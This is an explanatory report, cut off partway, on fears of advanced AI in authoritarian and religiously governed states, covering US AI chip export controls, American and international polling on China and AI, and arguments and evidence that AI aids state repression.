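# Fear of AI in the hands of authoritarian and religiously governed states, and its effect on export controls and AI governance

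## Which states do people have in mind, and what could be withheld from them?

Many people worry about how governments that voters cannot remove will use advanced artificial intelligence. They usually mean China, the only such state whose companies build models close to the best American ones. They also mention Russia, North Korea and Iran, and Iran raises the further worry of AI in states run by religious authorities. Partly because of these fears, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, tightening and loosening the restrictions several times. These specialised processors supply most of the computing power ("compute") for training and running AI models. The restrictions are aimed mainly at frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

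### Three fears

People who say they fear authoritarian AI can mean quite different things by it.

Some people fear that these states will use AI to repress their own citizens. Secret police have always had to choose whom to watch, because one officer can follow only so many telephone calls. Software that transcribes speech, reads messages and recognises faces removes much of that limit. A stronger version of this fear is that a ruler who automates the police and the army would no longer need people who might refuse an order.

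Others fear aggression abroad: cyberattacks, better weapons, espionage, propaganda in other countries' elections, or a military lead large enough to make threats work.

A less prominent fear is that a state could set the rules for AI through ordinary trade alone. A state that supplies much of the world's AI, or dominates the bodies that set technical standards, could decide which questions AI systems refuse to answer, what data they collect and what governments may do with that data.

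The fears call for different remedies. Face recognition is older than today's frontier models and runs on modest hardware, so a ban on the strongest chips does more to limit military uses than street cameras. Concern over who sets the rules for AI may even be a reason to sell, since a customer whom American firms turn away can buy from a Chinese one. US policy tries both to restrict exports and to promote them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls, announced new chip restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement gives national security as the reason and also commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI in general.) Human rights violations are also among the activities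 that can land a foreign organisation on a US restricted list, according to *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, a compliance guide from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory.

### Authoritarian and religiously governed states

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose rulers face few legal limits. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of autocracy, using data from V-Dem, a research project that collects ratings from more than 4,200 country experts. A "closed autocracy" holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An "electoral autocracy" does, but without enough free speech, free association or fairness at the polls for the vote to count as democratic. The report counts 92 autocracies of both kinds at the end of 2025, home to 74% of the world's people.

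Hardly anyone fears all 92 autocracies. V-Dem classes India, Hungary and Ukraine as electoral autocracies, but people who warn about authoritarian AI seldom have them in mind. Which states people fear depends a good deal on rivalry with the United States. The categories are also imprecise. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-off points arbitrary, because the underlying scores run along a continuous scale. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105.

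This uncertainty matters little for the states at the centre of the debate. Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, uses its own method to score countries from 0 to 100. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives China 9, Iran 10 and Russia 12, against 81 for the United States. Both sets of ratings describe 2025, so they predate the removal of Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, which a Freedom House column mentions in passing (HeraldNet's *It’s a free country* (2026)).

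A religiously governed state is one where clergy hold supreme power or where religious law is the basis of public law. The definition takes in very different systems:

- In Iran, the constitution places a senior cleric, the Supreme Leader, above an elected president and parliament. Nord and colleagues class the country as an electoral autocracy that may belong among the closed ones.
- In Afghanistan, the Taliban, a movement under clerical leadership, took power by force in 2021 and hold no national elections. It is a closed autocracy.
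- In Saudi Arabia, also a closed autocracy, a royal family rules. Islamic law is the basis of the legal system, but the clergy do not govern.

The two groups only partly overlap. All three of these states are autocracies, but most autocracies are not religiously governed, and China's ruling Communist Party is officially atheist. Vatican City also fits the religious definition, but it is not a source of concern. "Authoritarian" describes whether anyone can hold a government to account, while "religiously governed" describes where its authority and laws come from. Some people draw conclusions from the religious source of a government's authority about what it might do with a powerful weapon.

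### What could be withheld

A state can get AI by building it, renting it or copying it, and each route depends on things that another state might withhold. Only two of these things, machines and chips, have to pass through customs.

Chipmaking machines are the easiest to withhold. The most advanced ones, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, are about the size of a bus and hard to smuggle. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them, and the factories that buy them rely on its engineers and spare parts for years afterwards. The American government cannot withhold chipmaking equipment alone, because Dutch and Japanese firms sell it under their own governments' controls.

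Chips are harder to withhold. Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers, but they cannot tell from it who will end up with the servers. The usual problem is diversion, in which an approved buyer passes the goods to a forbidden one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* (2026) describes the indictment of three executives of Super Micro, an American server maker, as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, worth billions of dollars. An indictment is only an accusation, and the agency has an interest in publicizing its successes, but even an attempt on that scale suggests that border checks alone are a weak barrier.

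Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of buying the chips. A Chinese company could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without moving any hardware. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long held that this was not an export. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the agency's earlier reasoning that someone who provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts remote access for large customers. Chip sellers and data-centre operators must find out who owns the companies they serve.

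Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, given enough chips. Even a very large model's weights fit on a portable disk and can be stolen over a network, so protecting them means guarding the computers that hold them. This is impossible for open-weight models, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. The United States briefly had a control specifically on the weights of advanced models, under a January 2025 regulation that it never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's briefing, the November 2026 rule removed that control.

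A developer can also refuse access to a model. Most customers use models through the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the developer can turn them away based on their country or ownership. Those customers can try to get around this by using a reseller or faking their location. Anyone with access can also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, to transfer some of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights.

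Knowledge is the hardest to withhold, because researchers publish their methods and engineers change employers. Export law can still restrict some of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explain that an American company may need a licence to show controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. This rule on "deemed exports" covers secret designs but not published papers.

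### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Most US commercial exports don't need a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification* guidance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the official collection of US agency rules, whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American parts or technology, which is how the US can control exports of some chips made in Taiwan.

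Suppose a company wants to sell several hundred powerful AI chips to a foreign buyer. It starts with the item. The Commerce Control List gives every controlled product a code, and according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced AI chips fall under the code 3A090.a if they pass set thresholds for total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. It multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

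TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on long ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could stay under the TPP limit by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces.

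The controls also depend on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the one that matters most here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA (2026), drawing on the news site TechCrunch, counts China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The list follows the State Department's decisions about arms sales, as a note in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* explains, and was not designed for AI. Advanced chips also need a licence for some destinations outside this group, and Legal 500 puts the total at about 45.

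The seller then has to check who the buyer is. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by ordering through its German office. The buyer may also be on the Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that need special licences. BIS first published the list in 1997 to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A firm can be listed without having broken an export rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of government departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously. Affiliates of listed firms are a gap in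 the controls. A rule to cover them was issued in 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended it until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the pause.

Under the November 2026 rule, even chips sold to an otherwise lawful buyer need a licence if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them out in this way.

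If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the seller applies for one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides under a published review policy. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS will refuse the licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, while a "presumption of approval" means that it will normally grant it. "Case by case" means that BIS presumes neither outcome. A change in review policy can alter trade a great deal even if the list of controlled items stays the same. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

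A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the review policies for sales of advanced chips since November. Beside V-Dem's regime types they look like this:

| State | Regime type, 2025 | Review policy for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Presumption of denial; case by case for some weaker chips |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | Presumption of denial |
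| Afghanistan | Closed autocracy | Presumption of denial |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Presumption of denial |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy, possibly closed | Presumption of denial |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Presumption of approval; no licence for some pre-approved buyers |

Regime type does not determine the entries in the last column. The two Gulf monarchies are American partners, even though V-Dem puts them in no better a category than China.

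A seller who exports without a required licence can be prosecuted, and a criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The agency can also bar the offender from exporting and impose an administrative fine of $374,474 (the figure for 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's annual report records a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for shipping such equipment to a company on the Entity List.

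## What do polls show about these fears and about what people want done?

Most Americans tell pollsters that China's progress in AI worries them, and most want to keep at least the best chips from China. Most also want strict safety rules for AI at home, even if that lets China catch up. The strength of these views is much less certain, because support for withholding technology from China runs from 40% to about 90% depending on the question, and several of the organisations that pay for the polls are campaigning for a particular position. Nearly all of the polling concerns China, and most of it covers only Americans.

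Many of the samples have about 1,000 people. As a rough rule, the margin of error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of people asked, which gives about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 9 for a subgroup of 120. This margin covers only chance differences in who is sampled. Wording, question order and the answer options can shift a result much further.

### What people say they fear

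In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), three quarters of the respondents asked about China said they were concerned that it would develop more advanced AI than the United States. Pollsters interviewed 1,254 American adults between 26 May and 3 June and asked half of them the questions about China. The institute belongs to Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation.

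That figure alone is a poor guide to feelings about AI, because respondents were about as concerned about everything else on the list. Across the eleven items, concern ranged from 71% for China overtaking the American economy to 82% for its role in the fentanyl trade. People who distrust a country will probably say they are concerned about most things a pollster mentions. The share who were "extremely" concerned varied more between items. It was 45% for AI, 53% for Chinese spying on American citizens and 55% for Chinese purchases of American land. Censorship and surveillance inside China came last, at 37%. Americans object to repression in China, but they feel more strongly about what China might do to them.

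American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026) covered AI in more detail. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters on 1–5 May for this conservative think tank, which campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Respondents rated their concern about Chinese AI progress in six areas on a scale from 1 to 4. "Net concern" is the share who answered 3 or 4 minus the share who answered 1 or 2. Baby boomers' net concern was 83 for hacking, 77 for military uses and 51 for biological research. Members of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2006 in this sample) worried less than boomers about all six areas. Their highest score was 38, for surveillance. The chart labels this area only "surveillance", which could mean policing Chinese citizens or spying on Americans.

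YouGov also asked the 909 respondents who favoured at least some restriction on chip sales which argument for it they found most compelling:

| Argument for restricting sales | Would ban all sales | Would sell only less advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime | 44% | 26% |
| China takes American companies' technology and then pushes them out | 18% | 29% |
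| The US is in a race and should build the biggest lead it can | 17% | 18% |
| None of these is a good argument | 21% | 27% |

This is the most direct evidence on whether fear of authoritarian AI drives support for the controls. The argument about authoritarian regimes was the most popular of the three, chosen by about a third of all voters in the sample. These figures depend on reading the two rows of American Compass' chart in the order of its labels, which is the order its other charts use. If the rows are swapped, the argument is still the most popular, chosen by about 30% of all voters.

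Even a third may be too high. The option calls AI dangerous before it mentions authoritarian rule, so a person who distrusts AI in anyone's hands would naturally have picked it too.

Other pollsters combine even more threats in one question. In May 2026 Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI. It found that 83% were very or somewhat concerned about the misuse of AI by "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). That total would include people who worry only about online fraud. The next question was about government testing of advanced models before release, which 77% supported.

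TechNet, a technology industry association, used a similar fear to support a different policy. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November, and 69% said they would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the AI race. TechNet led with the finding that 75% want a single national AI policy, which would spare its member companies a separate law in each state.

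None of these polls included a question about AI in the hands of Iran or of religious rulers, and no other poll with such a question has surfaced. The Reagan Institute asked many questions about Iran, covering its nuclear programme, missiles, support for armed groups and control over oil shipping, but none of those questions was about AI. It is therefore unknown how far the public shares the worry about AI in religiously governed states.

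### Is China ahead, and does it matter?

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 and reported the results in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In the survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% named the United States, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

A poll by the London consultancy Public First, published the same month, had almost the reverse result. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that 51% of the poll's American respondents put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. Futurism reports that the other 25% answered "don't know". These answers add up to 100%, so Public First apparently did not offer "equal" as an option. That can explain only part of the difference, because even if everyone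 who answered "equal" to Pew Research Center had chosen the United States, its share would have been 30%, still below China's 36%. Public First also asked about "capability and innovation", a broader phrase that might bring Silicon Valley to mind. Neither poll supports a confident statement about which country Americans believe is winning.

The belief that China is strong in AI dates back to at least 2018. Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports a survey from that year in which each respondent rated either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. About 46% of those asked about American research rated it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about Chinese research. The United States led by most measures at the time.

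Polls also seem to conflict on how much Americans care about leading in AI because they offer different answer choices. Pew Research Center found that 43% consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% of little or no importance. The first two groups total 77%, close to the 79% who called a more advanced American AI "important" in a Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

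A YouGov poll for American Compass asked voters how important it is to win the AI race and included the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". A quarter of voters chose that answer, and only 50% called winning very or somewhat important. (The think tank's summary gives 54%, but its chart shows 32% plus 18%, and its main text describes an even split.) Some of the people who say in other polls that America should lead may only be agreeing that it is better to be first than second.

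### Selling chips to China

Americans sound toughest on chip sales. In the American Compass survey, 58% would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would allow only less advanced chips and 9% would allow the best ones.

YouGov reached these totals in two steps. It first asked respondents to choose between an argument for selling and one for prohibiting sales. It then offered everyone a middle course, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and let them switch to it. This is more careful than a single yes-or-no question because people who preferred a compromise could say so.

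The first step was not quite balanced, though, because only the case against selling included a reply to the other side. The case for selling was that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, and the reply was that China would never let an American company control its market.

The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) come from an online survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June. Of the respondents, 67% gave priority to "keeping powerful AI technology away from America's enemies", while 21% preferred to encourage innovation so that American companies could develop AI faster. On chips, 64% favoured restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security", while 25% favoured helping American companies sell more technology.

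These questions are hard to answer any other way. Few people want enemies to have powerful technology, and the first question left out who the enemies are and any downsides of keeping AI from them. The phrase "when needed" in the second presupposes that restrictions would protect the country, which is disputed. Respondents had also just answered questions about three bills to tighten export controls, and at least 60% supported each one. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, replaced "enemies" with the milder "adversaries" in its press release, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026).

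Sponsors with less at stake have found similar views. NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports on a May poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the polling firm Ipsos, in which 7 in 10 respondents would prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Yet 62% opposed a large cut in trade with China, and more saw the country as an economic threat (56%) than as a military one (29%).

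Many Americans evidently see no conflict between banning chip sales to China and trading more with it in other areas. American Compass classed 39% of voters as "China hawks", who regard China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even these hawks wanted President Trump to seek more economic cooperation at the May summit in Beijing, by 55% to 24%.

Support for the limits falls when the United States would get something in return for easing them. The Reagan Institute asked about a trade deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on advanced technology "that could have military uses", while China would supply rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. The deal was favoured by 48% and opposed by 44%. Half the sample answered the question, so the margin of error is about 4 points and the result is a statistical tie.

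Offering an undecided option also makes a large difference. In April 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies such as AI. According to Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025), 44% neither approved nor disapproved. Among those who took a side, about 70% approved, which matches the figure NPR reported a year later. More people probably do support restrictions than oppose them, as the other polls found, but the majorities in those polls appear to include many people who had no view until they were asked to pick one.

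| Poll | The choice on offer | For restrictions | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Compass, May 2026 | Sell the best AI chips, only weaker ones, or none | 58% none; 33% only weaker ones | 9% | – |
| NPR, May 2026 | Prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products | About 70% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Restrict sales "when needed", or help companies sell more | 64% | 25% | 11% |
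| Reagan Institute, June 2026 | Ease limits in exchange for minerals and farm purchases | 44% | 48% | 9% |
| Verasight, April 2025 | Approve, disapprove or neither | 40% | 17% | 44% |

### Safety rules or a lead over China?

Most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if these might cost the United States its lead over China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them wanted the rules than opposed them. Most voters were thus not swayed by the argument, common among American opponents of AI regulation, that strict rules would hand the lead to China.

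In Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred maximum speed. The result is more credible because the project is a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness, so it had no obvious interest in finding that people would accept slower progress. However, the question was about rules in general, so people who favored them might still oppose a particular law. Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not explore which rules people had in mind.

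Similar results have come from sponsors with quite different interests:

- In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that they favoured a careful approach to AI development, while 2 in 10 chose rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". The network published the poll of 1,001 people as Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, commissioned a survey in which safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology, as Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported.
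- In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans from June 2024, which appeared in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to being first with extremely powerful AI.

Many of the same voters also want to hold China back, which may seem contradictory. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, from March 2025, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development. In the 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, respondents favoured caution, but 63% also supported making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, and only 14% disagreed.

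Wanting to keep AI from enemies is compatible with wanting safety rules at home. Respondents to AI Policy Institute polling put keeping AI from enemies ahead of faster innovation, and respondents to Change Research polling put safety rules ahead of the lead over China. A public wary of AI in general would give both answers. None of these polls included a choice between controls on China and safety rules at home, so they cannot show which matters more to voters.

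### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people twice whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred allowing it. After people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits, while support for developing AI as fast as possible rose to 33%. The project says the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions.

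A shift of about 15 points is large, but the design probably exaggerates it. The same people answered both times. In between, they were asked whether the Chinese Communist Party was a greater danger than rapid AI development and whether it could be trusted to keep an agreement, which three quarters doubted. Repeating the original question after these is a strong hint that a different answer would be reasonable. There was no comparison group that heard nothing about China, so nobody can separate the effect of that hint from the effect of views about China.

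A randomised experiment avoids this problem by giving different people different texts. Zhang and Dafoe ran one in 2018. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist message said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
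- A message about the risks of an arms race warned that it could lead to catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A "common humanity" message gave the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all.

Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The nationalist message made little difference. The article with the Musk quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking version also warned of war but made little difference, so the Musk result may partly reflect the choice of spokesman or chance.

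Respondents' support for a stronger American military AI programme was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05.

This experiment can't show whether naming China matters, because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race with China. It is also eight years old and predates ChatGPT. We found no newer experiment that randomly varies whether a question mentions China.

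Two Fox News polls hint that mentioning China carries more weight with older voters. The December 2025 question presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China, and voters aged 65 and over were more inclined towards speed than those under 30. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, without giving China as a reason. This time older voters were more cautious. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 88% of those aged 65 and over chose protecting the public, against 66% of those under 30. The questions also differ in other ways, so the mention of China may not explain the reversal.

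Newer evidence also shows that fear of a foreign state is associated with support for a country's own military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military uses of AI. So were people who saw AI as risky, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as a dangerous necessity. The survey only measured existing attitudes, so it cannot show that distrust causes the support.

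### Differences by party and age

Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. In June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important (both figures include people who lean towards the party). The parties are closer on chips. In the American Compass survey, 67% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats supported a complete ban on sales to China, and the parties differed by only 3 points on the AI Policy Institute question about America's enemies.

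Most Democrats (57%) would encourage Chinese companies to invest in the United States, so their support for chip controls does not seem to come from general hostility to China. In a Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Party matters less to whether people want AI regulated at all, and the seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no effect of political ideology on this.

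Age divides Americans more sharply than party does. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over consider U.S. leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a similar rise with age. A complete ban on chip sales to China has the support of 69% of baby boomers and 39% of Generation Z. But another 49% of Generation Z would sell China only the weaker chips, which leaves about one in eight willing to sell the best. The sample included just 122 people from Generation Z, so the figures for that group could be off by about 9 points.

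Younger people may simply like China more. In the same survey, 68% of Generation Z welcomed Chinese investment. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found a similar pattern beyond the United States. In 19 of the 25 countries it covered, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group did, compared with 21% of the older group. If young people keep these views as they grow older, support for strict controls could weaken, but one round of polling cannot separate the effects of generation and age.

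### Opinion outside the United States

That 2025 survey of 25 countries asked people whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans and Japanese were among the most distrustful of China. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted it. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it.

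A year later, China ranked first in Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), which draws on interviews with 13,696 adults in 12 countries between February and May. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The two surveys covered different countries, and the later group was mostly middle-income, so the results don't show that China gained 16 points in a year. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The United States came first only in the Philippines.

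Trust in a country to "regulate effectively" is not a measure of whether people fear it will misuse AI. A person might expect a government with strict censorship to control AI companies very effectively and still not want to live under it. The answers also depend heavily on people's general opinion of the country. Among Peruvians, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

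Public First asked more directly about AI models in its survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which did not include China. In 11 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, more people said China was ahead in AI than said the United States was. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports "a clear majority" in each of the 11, but Chen puts the share at 40% or more in those three allies, which may not be a majority. But people trusted China's models less than American ones. Net trust, the share who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them, was +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China.

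GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of respondents named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalries. More than three quarters considered it important to keep their data in their own country. But people's stated trust is a weak guide to what they will use. The Next Web reports that most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

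## What is the case for keeping advanced AI from authoritarian states?

Three arguments support keeping advanced AI from authoritarian states. AI could let rulers repress their people without relying on human enforcers. It could give them military power that other countries cannot match. And a democracy with a large lead could take more time over safety than one with a rival close behind. The evidence is strongest for repression, though most of it concerns face recognition in the 2010s rather than frontier models. The military and safety arguments rest more on forecasts.

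### Who makes the case

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has made this case at the greatest length, in three essays since January 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the company's position through two imagined futures. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed Chinese distillation of American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the gaps stay open, and China is only a few months behind, adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells it cheaply around the world.

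Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, and limits on distillation would protect its main product. It might also find chips easier to buy if Chinese firms could not bid for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million when the second of Amodei's essays appeared in January 2026. It adds that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to influence regulation. Amodei rejects the charge. Anthropic's arguments can be judged on their merits, but many of the facts about its Chinese rivals also come from Anthropic, and those call for more caution.

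Others make parts of the same case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a lead over China for both military and safety reasons. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the military argument to Congress in January 2026. He and Amodei had written a newspaper article together a year earlier, so their views are not entirely independent.

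### Repression without willing enforcers

Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to act against a ruler's opponents. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army had to find another commander. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI could remove that limit.

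Amodei predicts several ways authoritarian governments could use future AI systems against their citizens. A very capable system could break into computers, read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Drones could follow individual citizens. A chatbot that had known someone for years could gradually change that person's opinions.

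Even if several great powers had advanced AI and none could defeat the others, each could still use it against its own people, who would have nothing comparable to resist with. Nuclear deterrence would not prevent this, because it only discourages attacks by other states.

The argument assumes that enforcers' reluctance restrains rulers today, and that AI could replace those enforcers. The obvious test is Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a huge scale. Anthropic points to security agencies' systematic use of face recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring there, and argues that people alone could not have managed repression on that scale.

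Xinjiang is good evidence that AI extends what a police state can do, but weaker evidence that it replaces human enforcers. The regional government also recruited tens of thousands of extra police and sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes, and it evidently found enough people willing to do the work. Enforcers' reluctance may restrain a government less when the targets belong to a minority and most of the enforcers do not.

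Cost may have limited close policing more than the risk that officers would refuse orders. Xinjiang has about 26 million inhabitants, so policing all of China as closely would take more than fifty times as many officers. Software that did most of the monitoring would make this far more affordable, even if every officer obeyed.

### Does AI help Chinese police prevent protest?

The most careful statistical evidence comes from a team of economists. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of records:

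- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports.
- Almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.
- A list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software.

They matched the contracts to the companies and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in the north-east ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

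Police bought more face recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures typically vary, face recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next three months.

Whether the software then reduced protest is harder to establish. Places that expect trouble buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but which no police force controls. From 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, they estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally bring. They then checked whether the same weather brought less unrest where police already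 had more AI. In simplified form, their result was:

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A + other factors

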